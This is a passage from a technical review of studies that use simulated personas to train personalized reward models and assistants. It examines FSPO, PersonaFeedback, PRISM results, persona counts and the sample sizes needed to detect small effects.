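Here h is the log ratio in the score formula for the preferred response, minus the same ratio for the rejected one. The loss is lowest when h equals a fixed value, which is 100 at the recommended β of 0.005, so training doesn't push the model to become ever more certain about easy pairs. The choice of loss mattered little. DPO, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the same scores, won 81.3% of comparisons on the main synthetic test, against 82.6% for IPO.

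There are 2⁸ = 256 possible ways to answer eight questions that each offer two responses. If every user answers the same eight questions, the model can therefore distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, whether it trained on 300 personas or 300,000. Singh and colleagues expect this restriction to help the model generalize to real people. That is plausible, since real and simulated users' choices have the same form, while their chat histories would differ in many ways.

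FSPO did better on held-out simulated users when its input included more of the user's earlier choices. It beat the model it started from 65.7% of the time with one earlier choice, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight.

In an optional extra step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. Singh and colleagues trained this step by favoring descriptions closer to the true persona, and the step raised the win rate to 90.3%. In their published example, the persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America interested in van life. The model inferred from her choices that she loves nature and values human connection over technology and material wealth. It recovered some of her tastes, which are what it needs to choose an answer for her, but none of her biographical details, such as her age, job or blog.

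### Building 1,500 people who disagree

The main dataset, Roleplay, starts from three traits: age, gender and geographic location. The team generated 30 personas for each combination of traits, 1,500 in total, which implies 50 combinations. GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask, as well as questions specific to a trait, such as an elderly person's question about retirement. The dataset has about 362,000 preference examples for training and development, or roughly 240 per persona.

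The responses to each question had to differ enough that these people would prefer different ones. Asking a language model to answer as a given persona produced similar responses, because the early personas were too vague. Singh and colleagues instead used viewpoint conditioning, in which the model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes a separate response from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, following a recipe book and taking a class.

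To measure the effect, they took ten responses to each of 100 prompts and computed the average cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings. Responses from Llama 3.2 3B, the small model they later trained, had a similarity of 0.96 when sampled with little randomness. More randomness lowered this only to 0.94. Answering as different personas lowered it to 0.81, viewpoint conditioning to 0.78, and viewpoint conditioning with several different language models to 0.71.

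These figures describe only the responses. The simulated users also have to choose differently from each other, and each has to choose consistently. If a persona's description contains nothing about diet, the simulated user may favor vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse for date night in the next, which gives the reward model noisy labels. The team discarded pairs where a simulated user's choice changed with the order of the two responses, but this doesn't help when a persona is too vague to have a preference.

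So the team refined the personas by giving GPT-4o a persona, a question and two responses. If the persona's description was enough to choose between the responses, GPT-4o did so. If not, it picked one at random and added something to the description that would lead a later judge to the same choice. One persona began as a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. After a question about starting a career in digital marketing, her description also said that she prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities. The team repeated this over a set of pairs, then relabelled all of the persona's data using the longer description.

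Singh and colleagues measured the improvement in consistency as the entropy of the labels. For a simulated user who picks one response with probability p, the entropy is

H = − p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 for someone who always makes the same choice and 0.69 for someone who tosses a coin. Refining the descriptions lowered it from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If every pair had the same entropy, this would be like a user going from picking their less favored response about a third of the time to about 3% of the time. GPT-4o both refined the descriptions and made the choices, so the drop means that GPT-4o interprets the longer descriptions consistently. A real person who fits the description might still choose differently.

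In this work, the best-known success with synthetic users, the team also deliberately limited how much the personas differed. They measured how often the personas disagreed and regenerated data when the disagreement was too high, because a model can transfer what it learns about one user to another only if their preferences overlap. They did not report the cutoff or compare different ones.

### Does a coin toss remove stereotypes?

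A language model may well fall back on stereotypes when it fills in a persona's tastes. When Singh and colleagues explain the cooking example, even they assign the video to younger, tech-savvy people and suggest the recipe book or class for older ones.

They argue that random choice in the refinement step weakens the link between demographics and taste. If a random pick decides each of N two-way choices, a persona can end up with any of 2^N combinations, including ones the language model would never have given to someone of that age and from that place. The persona's description records each random choice, so the simulated user applies the same taste to later questions. Without that record, the choices would be random every time and a reward model would have nothing to learn from them. They conclude that the data is not limited to what the language model has already learned about people.

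The argument is sound but limited, because GPT-4o picks at random only when it judges the description insufficient. When a persona's age or country seems to be enough to answer the question, GPT-4o chooses by stereotype. A language model also wrote both responses, from viewpoints that a language model listed, so choosing at random cannot give a persona a preference that none of the responses express.

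The more serious limit is that GPT-4o still determines which tastes go together, even when the original choice is random. Suppose that a random pick gives a persona a little-known film over a nature documentary for family night. GPT-4o then has to put a reason into the description, perhaps that this person likes unconventional stories, and that reason influences the persona's choices about books, travel and restaurants. A user-conditioned reward model depends entirely on such connections, because it predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones. If every choice were independent, eight of them would not help predict the ninth. If GPT-4o connects tastes differently from how they are connected in real people, the reward model will learn the wrong connections, and more personas from the same procedure will reinforce them.

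The sample personas in the paper also suggest that the personas still share some tastes. A 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst, a 46-year-old journalist and a 23-year-old African activist all care about sustainability. The analyst and a 51-year-old artist from Asia both like films about social issues. Four examples are weak evidence, but Singh and colleagues printed three of them to illustrate how diverse the personas are.

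### What the 50 people preferred

On Roleplay, Singh and colleagues first gave GPT-4o the persona of a held-out simulated user and had it compare answers. The table gives each method's win rate against Llama 3.2 3B, the model that FSPO started from.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model with the true persona | Full description | 90.9% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Earlier choices | 90.3% |
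| FSPO | Earlier choices | 82.6% |
| Pooled training with IPO | None | 72.4% |
| VPL, an earlier personalized method | Earlier choices | 67.3% |
| Starting model with examples in its input | Earlier choices | 63.2% |

The fourth row matters most for interpreting the human study because it shows that a model trained on the same preferences, without any information about the user, won 72.4% of the time. About two thirds of FSPO's gain over the starting model therefore came from learning what simulated users like in general, and the remaining third came from adapting to the individual.

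For the human study, the team recruited 50 people through Prolific, split evenly across genders and continents. Participants first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices to adapt to each person. They then compared FSPO's response with a comparison model's response on eleven new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the starting model and 72.3% against a version fine-tuned on the varied responses in the synthetic dataset.

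Chance does not plausibly explain the 68.2% result. The reported significance test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats all 550 answers as independent, although each person gave eleven. If each person's answers had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 550 answers would be worth about 183 independent ones, by the formula for correlated users. The standard error would then be about 3.4 percentage points instead of the reported 1.9, and 68.2% would still be far above 50%.

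A better alternative explanation is that FSPO's answers were more appealing to everyone. On simulated users, pooled training produced most of the gain, but the 50 people never compared FSPO with the pooled model. They compared it with two other models, neither of which had been preference-trained on the synthetic data. To test this explanation, the study needed a control in which FSPO answered each person using another participant's choices. If people had still preferred its answers 68% of the time, none of the advantage would have come from personalization. The control would have taken little extra work, because the team had already generated responses for every possible combination of choices.

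The win rate against the starting model fell from 82.6% with simulated users to 68.2% with real ones, so a little over half of the margin above 50% remained. The 14-point drop may not all be simulator bias, because the two tests differed in other ways. GPT-4o could read the whole persona and is probably a more consistent judge than a person paid to read twenty pairs of responses. The mix of people and, to some extent, the questions also differed.

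Singh and colleagues also controlled the form of the answers. They prompted the starting model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, to match FSPO's answers, and made sure that both responses offered the same number of viewpoints. These controls stop FSPO from winning just by being longer or tidier, but they also remove length, formatting and directness from the comparison, and real users disagree about all three.

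The questions were mostly requests for recommendations, such as what to do on a weekend in San Francisco. The team left out questions about values, partly because personalizing political answers could reinforce people's existing biases. So the study provides no evidence about cases where users differ in more than taste, such as the grieving user who wants a religious answer.

### Did the variety of the data matter?

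Singh and colleagues' experiments don't establish their abstract's claim that both high diversity and consistent structure in the data are "crucial" for transfer to real users. They showed that viewpoint conditioning makes responses less similar and that refinement makes labels more consistent. But they did not show people answers from a model trained on the less varied responses or on the unrefined personas. They also did not train a model on 100 personas for comparison with the 1,500.

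The ablation that comes closest varies the amount of data for each user:

| Share of each user's preference data | Win rate, simulated users |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70.1% |
| 25% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 78.3% |
| 100% | 82.6% |

Singh and colleagues describe this as a monotonic increase, although the win rate drops slightly between 10% and 25%. FSPO trained on a quarter of the data or less does worse than the pooled model trained on all of it. This result can help researchers decide how many judgments to collect from each persona, but not how many personas to write, because the experiment reduces only the number of labels per persona. It also measures success on simulated users, who share any errors in the training data.

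The same paper tests coverage more directly with a smaller dataset, Reviews, in which users want film and book reviews that are positive or negative, and concise or verbose. Some test users had combinations that did not occur in training, such as concise and negative. Given eight earlier choices from each user, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the kinds of users it had trained on and 73.6% for the new combinations. When the model first wrote a description of the user, the figures were 92.3% and 84.6%. So the model handles new mixtures of familiar tastes fairly well, though its win rate drops by about seven or eight points. The team knew that training covered both axes of taste because it had chosen them, but a developer writing personas for real users can't be sure of covering the ways those users' tastes differ.

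### The surprising accuracy on PRISM

An appendix to the FSPO paper reports that FSPO predicted held-out preferences on PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for a pooled model trained with IPO. This result would settle much of the question if taken at face value, but other published methods reach 65% to 68% on PRISM or on filtered parts of it, and personalization typically adds a few points at most, not 21.

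Whether FSPO's result on PRISM supports synthetic data depends on what the model was trained on. Singh and colleagues write that they ran FSPO "on the PRISM Alignment Dataset" and that the result shows generalization to a held-out user. The most natural reading is that they trained both FSPO and the pooled model on some PRISM users and tested them on others. The pooled model's 61.7% fits this reading, since it is close to the 64.4% that Cai and colleagues found for a pooled model trained on PRISM. If this reading is right, the experiment involved no simulated users, and the result is evidence for FSPO's way of adapting to a user but not for synthetic data. If the team had instead trained on Roleplay alone, this would be by far the strongest evidence of transfer from personas to real people, and they would probably have given it more than four sentences in an appendix.

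The accuracy must be so much higher than the pooled model's because of something that came in with the user's earlier choices. Selecting easier pairs, for example by keeping only those with very different ratings, could also raise accuracy, but it should have helped the pooled model too, and that model's accuracy is ordinary.

It may be genuine adaptation or a data leak, which is easy to create by accident with PRISM. A participant's ratings of four opening responses give six preference pairs. If the earlier choices in the model's input include A over B and B over C, the model can infer A over C without learning anything about the person. Later turns of the same conversation leak even more, because they continue from the response that the participant rated highest. If the earlier choices include one of these turns, the model can use it to identify the highest-rated opening response.

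Keeping each conversation entirely on one side of the split would prevent both leaks. Singh and colleagues did not report how they split the data, how many earlier choices they used or which pairs they kept. Until someone repeats the experiment with separate conversations, the 82.8% should carry little weight, and it is probably not evidence about persona diversity at all.

### A reward model trained on 1,500 other personas

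*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with its own training data, also uses 1,500 training personas. The team had a language model expand profiles of 20 real people into 1,700 personas with habits, interests and social lives. Human reviewers removed those that seemed contradictory, idealized or stereotyped. The team kept 200 personas for testing and used the rest for training.

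The test has 8,298 pairs of responses. Nine human evaluators judged which response was more helpful and better suited to a given persona, and their majority choice became the correct answer. In easy pairs, one response suits the persona while the other is generic or doesn't fit. In hard pairs, both responses are personalized to a similar degree, and the evaluators agreed only moderately. As in the PERSONA testbed, this is a human test only in a limited sense, because the evaluators followed written criteria to choose on behalf of a fictional person and did not state their own preferences.

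Tao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 10,000 questions with and without the persona in its input, and labelled the answer written with the persona as preferred. They added 3,632 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, and trained small reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. For comparison, they trained the same models on HelpSteer2 alone. The table gives accuracy on questions written for a specific persona.

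| Starting model | Easy pairs: HelpSteer2 only | Easy pairs: with persona data | Hard pairs: HelpSteer2 only | Hard pairs: with persona data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.6% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.6% | 88.7% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 71.7% | 88.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |

The persona data raised average accuracy across the whole benchmark by 6 to 20 points, and Tao and colleagues conclude that such simple data works. The results by difficulty suggest a narrower conclusion. Accuracy rose steeply on easy pairs, which, like the training data, require the model to tell a tailored answer from a generic one. On hard pairs, where the model has to decide which of two tailored answers better suits a particular person, 10,000 extra examples from 1,500 personas added only two to four points.

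Much of the gain on easy pairs could come from a shortcut, favoring the wordier response. Tao and colleagues used an existing reward model to rate the responses on several qualities, and in 84% of the easy persona-specific pairs, the correct response had the higher verbosity rating. A model that had learned only this shortcut could therefore do very well on those pairs. As in the PERSONA testbed, adding personas would only reinforce it.

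FSPO has to infer what a user is like from past choices and then apply it, while the reward models in PersonaFeedback can read the persona. Tao and colleagues tested several large language models with the persona, with excerpts retrieved from the persona's history, and with neither. The full persona clearly helped, but the excerpts were hardly better than nothing, in part because they often omitted the relevant fact. For example, the excerpts for a user who asked what to eat after skiing left out that the user came from the cold northeast of China. Good results from a model that can read the persona are therefore a poor guide to how it would do with real users, who don't come with a description.

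### An assistant trained on 1,000 personas

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of preference. Its assistant speaks up unprompted, for instance with a reminder while the user is cooking, and has to learn when people welcome this and when they find it intrusive. Collecting these preferences from real people would mean following them through their days, which makes simulation especially attractive.

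The team sampled 1,000 adult personas from a public collection based on US census statistics. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each persona, and at various moments in that week an assistant proposed an action. The simulated user then judged the proposal and explained how the assistant should have acted. This produced about 100,000 training examples, each labeled with which of five kinds of preference it involved: timing, priorities among tasks, how much the assistant may do without asking, communication style and adaptation to the surroundings.

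Xuan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the small Llama model that FSPO used. One learned only to produce the preferred response, while the other also learned to identify the kinds of preference involved. The original model agreed with simulated users about whether to speak up at a given moment 14% of the time, compared with 39% for the version that learned only responses and 82% for the version that also learned the kinds of preference. Simulated users' ratings of the interactions, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.80, 0.86 and 0.92 respectively. Both fine-tuned versions used the same simulated population, so the large difference between them came from what the examples taught about each choice rather than from the number of personas. Xuan and colleagues caution that the timing measure follows the same scheme of preferences as the training, which favors the version that learned the scheme.

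The dataset also shows simulator bias unusually clearly. The sampled personas match their census-based source closely, with every demographic category within three percentage points. The daily schedules GPT-4.1 wrote for them are much less representative. Work and productivity made up 24.0% of the simulated activities, compared with 6.5% in the American Time Use Survey for respondents with similar demographics, while travel made up 8.0% compared with 17.4%. Xuan and colleagues see this as a tilt toward situations where an assistant is useful, and consider the schedules plausible enough for training. Still, a developer who checked only the personas' demographics would have missed this bias.

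To see whether the simulated preferences made sense, five people rated 600 of them, some more than once. They found 67.4% usable, 24.9% borderline and 7.7% unusable. As in PersonaFeedback, they judged whether a preference would suit a fictional character.

The assistant then adapts to its real user. When the user rejects a suggestion and describes what they wanted instead, the system computes the difference between the model's internal activations for the wanted and the rejected behavior. It then adds a multiple of that difference to the model's activations from then on. The model's parameters stay fixed, so this can run on a phone. In simulation, this method worked about as well as further preference training for each user.

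In one study, 34 people read illustrated everyday scenarios and compared responses, and they more often preferred the personalized assistant. They also reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. By then the assistant had also received feedback from the participants themselves, so these results can't show how much the 1,000 simulated personas contributed.

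## What changes when only the number or variety of personas changes?

A clean experiment would train several reward models on the same number of preference pairs, built from the same prompts and responses, and change only how many personas supplied the labels or how much those personas disagreed. It would then score each model on feedback from a diverse set of real users, such as PRISM. No published study appears to have done this, although one could be reported in an appendix. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of this design.

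Barreto and colleagues varied the number of raters, and Eldagla and colleagues varied how much users differed, but both tested their reward models on artificial users. FSPO's ablation changed the number of labels per persona and kept the personas fixed. The other experiments either don't train a reward model or don't vary who supplies the preferences.

### One assistant trained with personas, one without

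In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, changing the simulated user between runs and keeping almost everything else fixed. A language model played the user for up to five turns, two other language models scored the conversation for helpfulness, and training made high-scoring behavior more likely. Each run started from the same chatbot and used the same judges, the same scoring instructions and roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

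Two of their training runs differ only in the personas. In both, each conversation started with a real person's first message from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and Qwen2.5 14B wrote the user's later messages. In one run, Qwen always followed the same description of a typical user, who puts little effort into messages and sometimes makes mistakes. In the other, it followed a description drawn at random from a small pool that also included users who are impatient, go off topic, ask for things a chatbot can't do, or type carelessly.

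| Test | One description | Pool of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items satisfied on WildBench | 56.6% | 57.7% |
| Score with role-played users, one description | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Score with role-played users, pool of descriptions | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Score with a simulator fine-tuned on real users | 78.2 | 80.3 |
| Score with a simulator fine-tuned on later real users | 74.7 | 76.8 |

In WildBench, a chatbot writes the next response in each of 1,024 real conversations, and language models check that response against a list of requirements. The chatbot trained on the pool won 51.0% of direct comparisons on this benchmark, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. This result is consistent with both no benefit and an advantage of almost four points.

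The last two rows are more favorable to variety. Neither chatbot had trained with those two simulators, and the pool added about two points with each simulator, well outside the reported margins of 0.3 points. But those margins only account for the sampling of test conversations. Suh and colleagues trained each version once per chatbot size, so the two points could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

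Other changes to the simulated user had larger effects. Opening with a real first message instead of an invented one gave a win rate of 55.2%. A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages produced a chatbot that beat the persona-pool version 58.5% of the time. Using a larger, more capable model to play the personas made no significant difference. In *MIMESIS* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 with a purpose-trained simulator as the simulated user in training raised agents' average score from 26.1 to 29.5 across nine user models not used in training, with gains on all nine.

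Suh and colleagues also ran a study in which 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two chatbots side by side. The chatbot trained on the simplest role-played users won 50.6% of comparisons with the original chatbot, and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. The study did not include the chatbot trained on the persona pool, so it provides no human evidence about personas.

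The experiment also varied the users' behavior much more than their preferences. The judges could see the user's goal and the messages but not the persona, and they applied the same standards of usefulness and clarity to everyone. An impatient persona wrote "too long" more often. In a preference dataset, the same persona would pick the shorter response, and a reward model would have to learn that some people prefer shorter responses.

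### Agents that hear only part of the reply

An impatient persona differs from a careful one in what it says, what it leaves out and when it gives up, so it is hard to tell which difference affected training. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by varying only how much of the user's reply reaches the agent. The team trained small agents that use software tools to make bookings or handle retail requests. The simulated user always spoke clearly and knew the same things, but each sentence of its reply had a 0, 0.2 or 0.4 probability of being replaced with a note that it was inaudible. A mixed condition rotated these three levels during training, and a curriculum raised the level gradually.

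The table gives the success rate of the larger agent (4 billion parameters) on booking tasks when it missed about 40% of what the user said.

| Users in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always clear | 74.6% |
| 20% of sentences missing | 77.1% |
| 40% of sentences missing | 74.8% |
| Mixed | 77.8% |
| Curriculum | 75.4% |

Mixed training came out three points ahead of training on clear users only, but three runs of the same configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. For the smaller agent, the mixed and curriculum conditions lowered success with clear users by 9 to 11 points. Bao and colleagues conclude that neither condition helped with unclear users beyond the noise between runs.

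Training on the same unclear users helped more when the learning algorithm changed. The standard algorithm gives every turn in a conversation the same credit for the final outcome, so a useful question and a pointless repeated search count equally. With the modified algorithm, the agent writes down what the task needs and what is missing, and training compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. This raised the smaller agent's success rate with unclear users from 72.0% to 76.8%. An agent trained with the modified algorithm on clear users alone did at least as well with unclear users as one trained on unclear users with the standard algorithm, so the algorithm seems to have mattered more than exposure to unclear users.

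Similarly, a reward model could fail to benefit from varied personas if the developer pools their labels, because it would be trained without information about which choices came from the same persona. A disappointing result would then be weak evidence against the personas themselves.

### Three preference descriptions instead of one

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) includes an experiment that varies the number of preference descriptions per prompt. Its assistant, Janus, receives a description of what the user wants before it answers, for example that the user is a beginner who likes step-by-step explanations. The team combined values from a hand-written list of 107 to produce three descriptions for each of about 66,000 prompts, and a matching answer for each description. They then trained versions of Janus on one, two or three descriptions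 per prompt.

| Descriptions per prompt | Training examples | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66,000 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 197,000 | 4.20 |

The scores are unweighted averages over five test sets, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. (For three descriptions, the ablation table conflicts with the same model's scores elsewhere in the paper, apparently because some numbers are in the wrong columns. The 4.20 is based on those other scores.) Each added description also added 66,000 examples, and the paper presents the result as an effect of more data. But adding both changed the score by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale, so neither can have had much effect unless the two effects canceled out.

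Another ablation in the same paper suggests that including descriptions of whose preferences each answer serves matters more than the number of descriptions. Janus scored 3.88 when trained on generally helpful answers, 4.01 when trained on tailored answers without their descriptions, and 4.17 when trained on tailored answers with them. The project also trained a reward model, but it tested the effect of the number of descriptions only on Janus, the assistant.

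### How quickly a survey average settles

Survey simulation shows more directly how error changes with the number of personas. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) used twelve language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries, from Iceland to Ghana. The team built personas by turning real respondents' answers to ten questions about values into sentences, such as a statement that the person opposes homosexuality. The models used these personas to answer 35 other questions. The team then averaged the answers for each country and compared the result with the real average.

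The error fell quickly over the first few personas and then leveled off, so Abels and colleagues concluded that a small sample captures much of the benefit. We would expect this pattern if simulated users share an error, because averaging over more of them cancels only the errors specific to each user.

Changing what the personas contained still helped after adding more of them had stopped helping. At the same number of personas, descriptions of values gave a lower error than descriptions of age, gender and education. They also did better than giving the model the respondent's raw survey answers. The error was lower when the descriptions were worded to discourage the language model from drawing broader conclusions, such as assuming that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything.

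The study did not train a reward model, and its curve describes national averages. An average can settle after fifty people even if the fifty-first has a new combination of views. A pooled reward model might therefore stop improving at about the same point as the survey average, while a user-conditioned model could keep learning from new combinations. Abels and colleagues warn that accurate averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

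### More spread, but from where?

Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones. Abels and colleagues corrected this with a calibration step. Let p_k be the probability that a simulated respondent gives answer k, and r_k the position of that answer on the scale. The calibrated probability is

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β·r_k)

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution. Flattening alone would also move the average toward the middle of the scale, so the second factor offsets this shift, with β chosen to keep the average unchanged.

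Suppose a simulated respondent gives the four answers to a question with probabilities of 2%, 8%, 80% and 10%, for an average of 2.98. With T = 2, flattening alone would lower the average to 2.85. With the correction, the probabilities become about 6%, 14%, 56% and 24%. The average stays at 2.98, and the variance more than doubles. The team chose T for each question using real answers to all the other questions, and the calibrated distributions matched the real ones much more closely.

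This method works for a survey that reports totals, but it may not help a reward model that has to learn about individuals. As written, it makes each persona's own answer more random without making the personas differ more consistently from each other. The added disagreement is therefore random, and a user-conditioned model can't learn anything from it.

### What do personas add to random sampling?

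If randomness can supply disagreement, a developer might not need personas at all. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried this with reward models. They started from existing datasets with one human label per pair and had Llama 3 70B judge every pair ten times, with some randomness and no persona. If k of n sampled judgments favor the first response, their measure of agreement is

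m = | k − n/2 | / (n/2)

so a 10–0 split gives 1, a 9–1 split gives 0.8 and a 5–5 split gives 0. They subtracted m from the score difference in the usual loss:

L = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

The human label still determines which response is y⁺, and the sampled judgments determine only the size of the target gap, m. On a unanimous pair, a score difference of 1 now leaves a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. An evenly split pair has the same loss as before. Oddly, m doesn't depend on which response the sampled judgments favor, so if Llama unanimously disagrees with the human label, training pushes for a larger gap in favor of the human's choice.

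For the test, three annotators looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs with more than one acceptable answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The correlation rose most on PRISM, from 0.472 to 0.658, but that result is based on only 25 pairs.

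This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 106 pairs, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.69. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that range suggests, but probably not precise enough to rule out chance. The baseline was also a downloaded model, whereas the team trained their own version and tried several learning rates. A model trained the same way with m set to zero would have shown how much the sampled judgments contributed. The target was three people's guesses about the public, not the choices of many identified users.

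The experiment had no persona condition, but we can calculate how the two approaches would differ. Suppose 60% of labels favor the religious response on both the grieving user's prompt and a second prompt that also has a religious and a secular response. If the labels are independent random samples, the same labeler picks the religious response both times in 36% of cases. If they come from personas who are consistently religious or secular, this happens in 60% of cases. Each prompt's labels split 60/40 in both datasets, so a pooled reward model has the same loss on both and learns the same scores. Only the persona dataset lets a user-conditioned model learn that someone who chose religious comfort once will probably do so again.

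Personas can therefore help a pooled model only by producing more realistic votes than sampling does, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the survey study, value personas predicted national averages better than asking the model to answer as a typical person. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found roughly the opposite when it simulated where people first click in an interface. Its many individually simulated personas chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task. In 96% of tasks, their clicks were further from the real distribution than those from a single prompt that simulated the whole population. When personas agree this much, adding more of them could still produce the same clicks.

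Researchers could measure what personas add to a user-conditioned model by shuffling each pair's labels among the personas who judged it. This keeps every vote count the same and removes only the consistency of each persona's choices across pairs. If training on the shuffled labels didn't lower accuracy on real users, the personas would have added nothing that random sampling could not.

### More real people, or more choices from each?

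Experiments with real raters could show, without simulator bias, what happens when more people contribute, but few separate the number of people from the amount of data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that its shared scoring functions improved with more PRISM training data. It added users and response pairs together, so either could have caused the improvement.

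*Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) varied the number of real users whose records trained a model to write persona descriptions. The descriptions improved as the number rose from 100 to 300 to 500, but hardly improved further at 1,000. More users again meant more training data. The study measured how well the descriptions matched the users' records, not how well anything predicted their preferences, so it doesn't establish 500 as even a rough target for the number of personas.

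On the other side of the trade, Zhang and colleagues varied how many past choices their P-GenRM model received from each user. This is the experiment on the Chatbot Arena users of PersonalRewardBench:

| Past choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% ± 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% ± 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% ± 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% ± 1.6 |

Going from one choice to three added almost 13 points, far more than any change to a training population has been shown to add on real users. The fourth choice added nothing. The benchmark has few Chatbot Arena users, though, so the gains may level off at a different number of choices in other data.

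The same team varied the number of prototypes, the typical users that P-GenRM derives from its training users and uses to find people similar to a new user. On PRISM, accuracy was 65.3% with no prototypes, 66.3% with 25, 67.5% with 50, 67.3% with 100 and 67.2% with 125. The reported error ranges are 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the results from 50 upward are effectively tied. Accuracy with no prototypes is identical to the model's accuracy without repeated scoring, which suggests that part of the gain from zero to 25 prototypes came from averaging several scorings. Unlike personas, prototypes don't label data. Adding more divides the same real people into finer groups, and 50 groups seem to have been enough.

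None of these experiments increases the number of raters while keeping the total number of judgments fixed. According to the theory, adding raters is better than collecting more judgments from each one, but this has not been tested directly on real feedback.

### What else grows with the number of personas

Changing the number of personas also changes the total number of labels, the number of labels per persona, or both. Suppose a developer has 30 personas with 400 labels each, or 12,000 labels in total. Increasing to 300 personas with 400 labels each also multiplies the total by ten. Using 300 personas with 40 labels each keeps the total at 12,000 but gives the model less information about each persona. With 3,000 personas, the same total leaves only four labels each, which is too few to show the model eight of a persona's earlier choices and test it on a ninth, as FSPO does.

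Adding personas can also change the prompts and responses in the training data. If each new persona labels its own prompts, the reward model trains on more varied text, which could improve its accuracy on real users even if all the personas had identical tastes. If all personas label the same pairs, a fixed number of labels covers fewer pairs as the number of personas grows. For example, 12,000 labels could cover 400 pairs with 30 personas, but only 40 pairs with 300.

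One way around this is to keep the 400 pairs and have each of the 300 personas judge a random 40 of them. Each pair still gets 30 labels on average and the total is still 12,000, so only the number of personas and the labels per persona change. For a pooled model, which ignores who gave each label, this comes very close to changing the persona count alone. For a user-conditioned model, the comparison needs another arm with 300 personas and 400 labels each, to show how much accuracy the model lost by having fewer labels from each persona.

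When an experiment adds data along with personas, the extra data can make the personas look more or less helpful than they are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million preference pairs to a reward model's training data without checking their quality and got almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs helped steadily. If new personas come with many careless labels, the labels could hide a real benefit of variety.

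Persona spread is at least as hard to isolate. Longer and more distinctive descriptions make personas disagree more, but they also make each persona more consistent, as FSPO's refinement step did. A reward model trained on these personas' labels could improve just because the labels are less noisy. In the experiment by Eldagla and colleagues, the number of artificial users also fell as their spread rose.

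Training time can also change the result. In an exploratory experiment, Bao and colleagues trained agents with users simulated by either a smaller or a larger language model. After four passes through the data, each agent did better with the kind of user it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the ordering had reversed. Comparing 30 and 300 personas at a single checkpoint could mislead in the same way, especially if a model memorizes 30 personas sooner than 300.

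### How much real feedback would reveal a two-point difference?

Personalization itself adds a few points at most on PRISM, and the effect of persona count is probably no larger. Suppose that a model trained on few personas has an accuracy of 63% on real users, and one trained on many has 65%. If a separate set of independent judgments tests each model, the number of judgments needed per model is

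n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.63 and p₂ = 0.65, this gives about 9,000. To tell 64% from 65%, it would take about 36,000.

Some people are easier to predict than others, so judgments from the same person are correlated, and the formula for correlated users applies here too. With 20 judgments per user and a modest correlation of 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises from 9,000 to about 17,600. That would take about 880 users, more than the 723 PRISM users in PersonalRewardBench.

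Scoring both models on the same pairs brings the number down. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart. What matters is d, the share of pairs that exactly one of the models gets right:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Two models that differ only in their personas should agree on most pairs. If they disagree on 20% of pairs (d = 20%), about 3,900 shared pairs are enough to detect a two-point effect, and if they disagree on 10%, about 2,000 are enough. Assuming the same correlation of 0.05 between one user's results raises the 20% figure to about 8,200. The 378 PRISM users in the benchmark's test group have roughly 8,700 pairs, some of which have to serve as past choices. The largest filtered benchmark of real users is thus only just big enough to detect a two-point effect, and much too small to detect a one-point effect.

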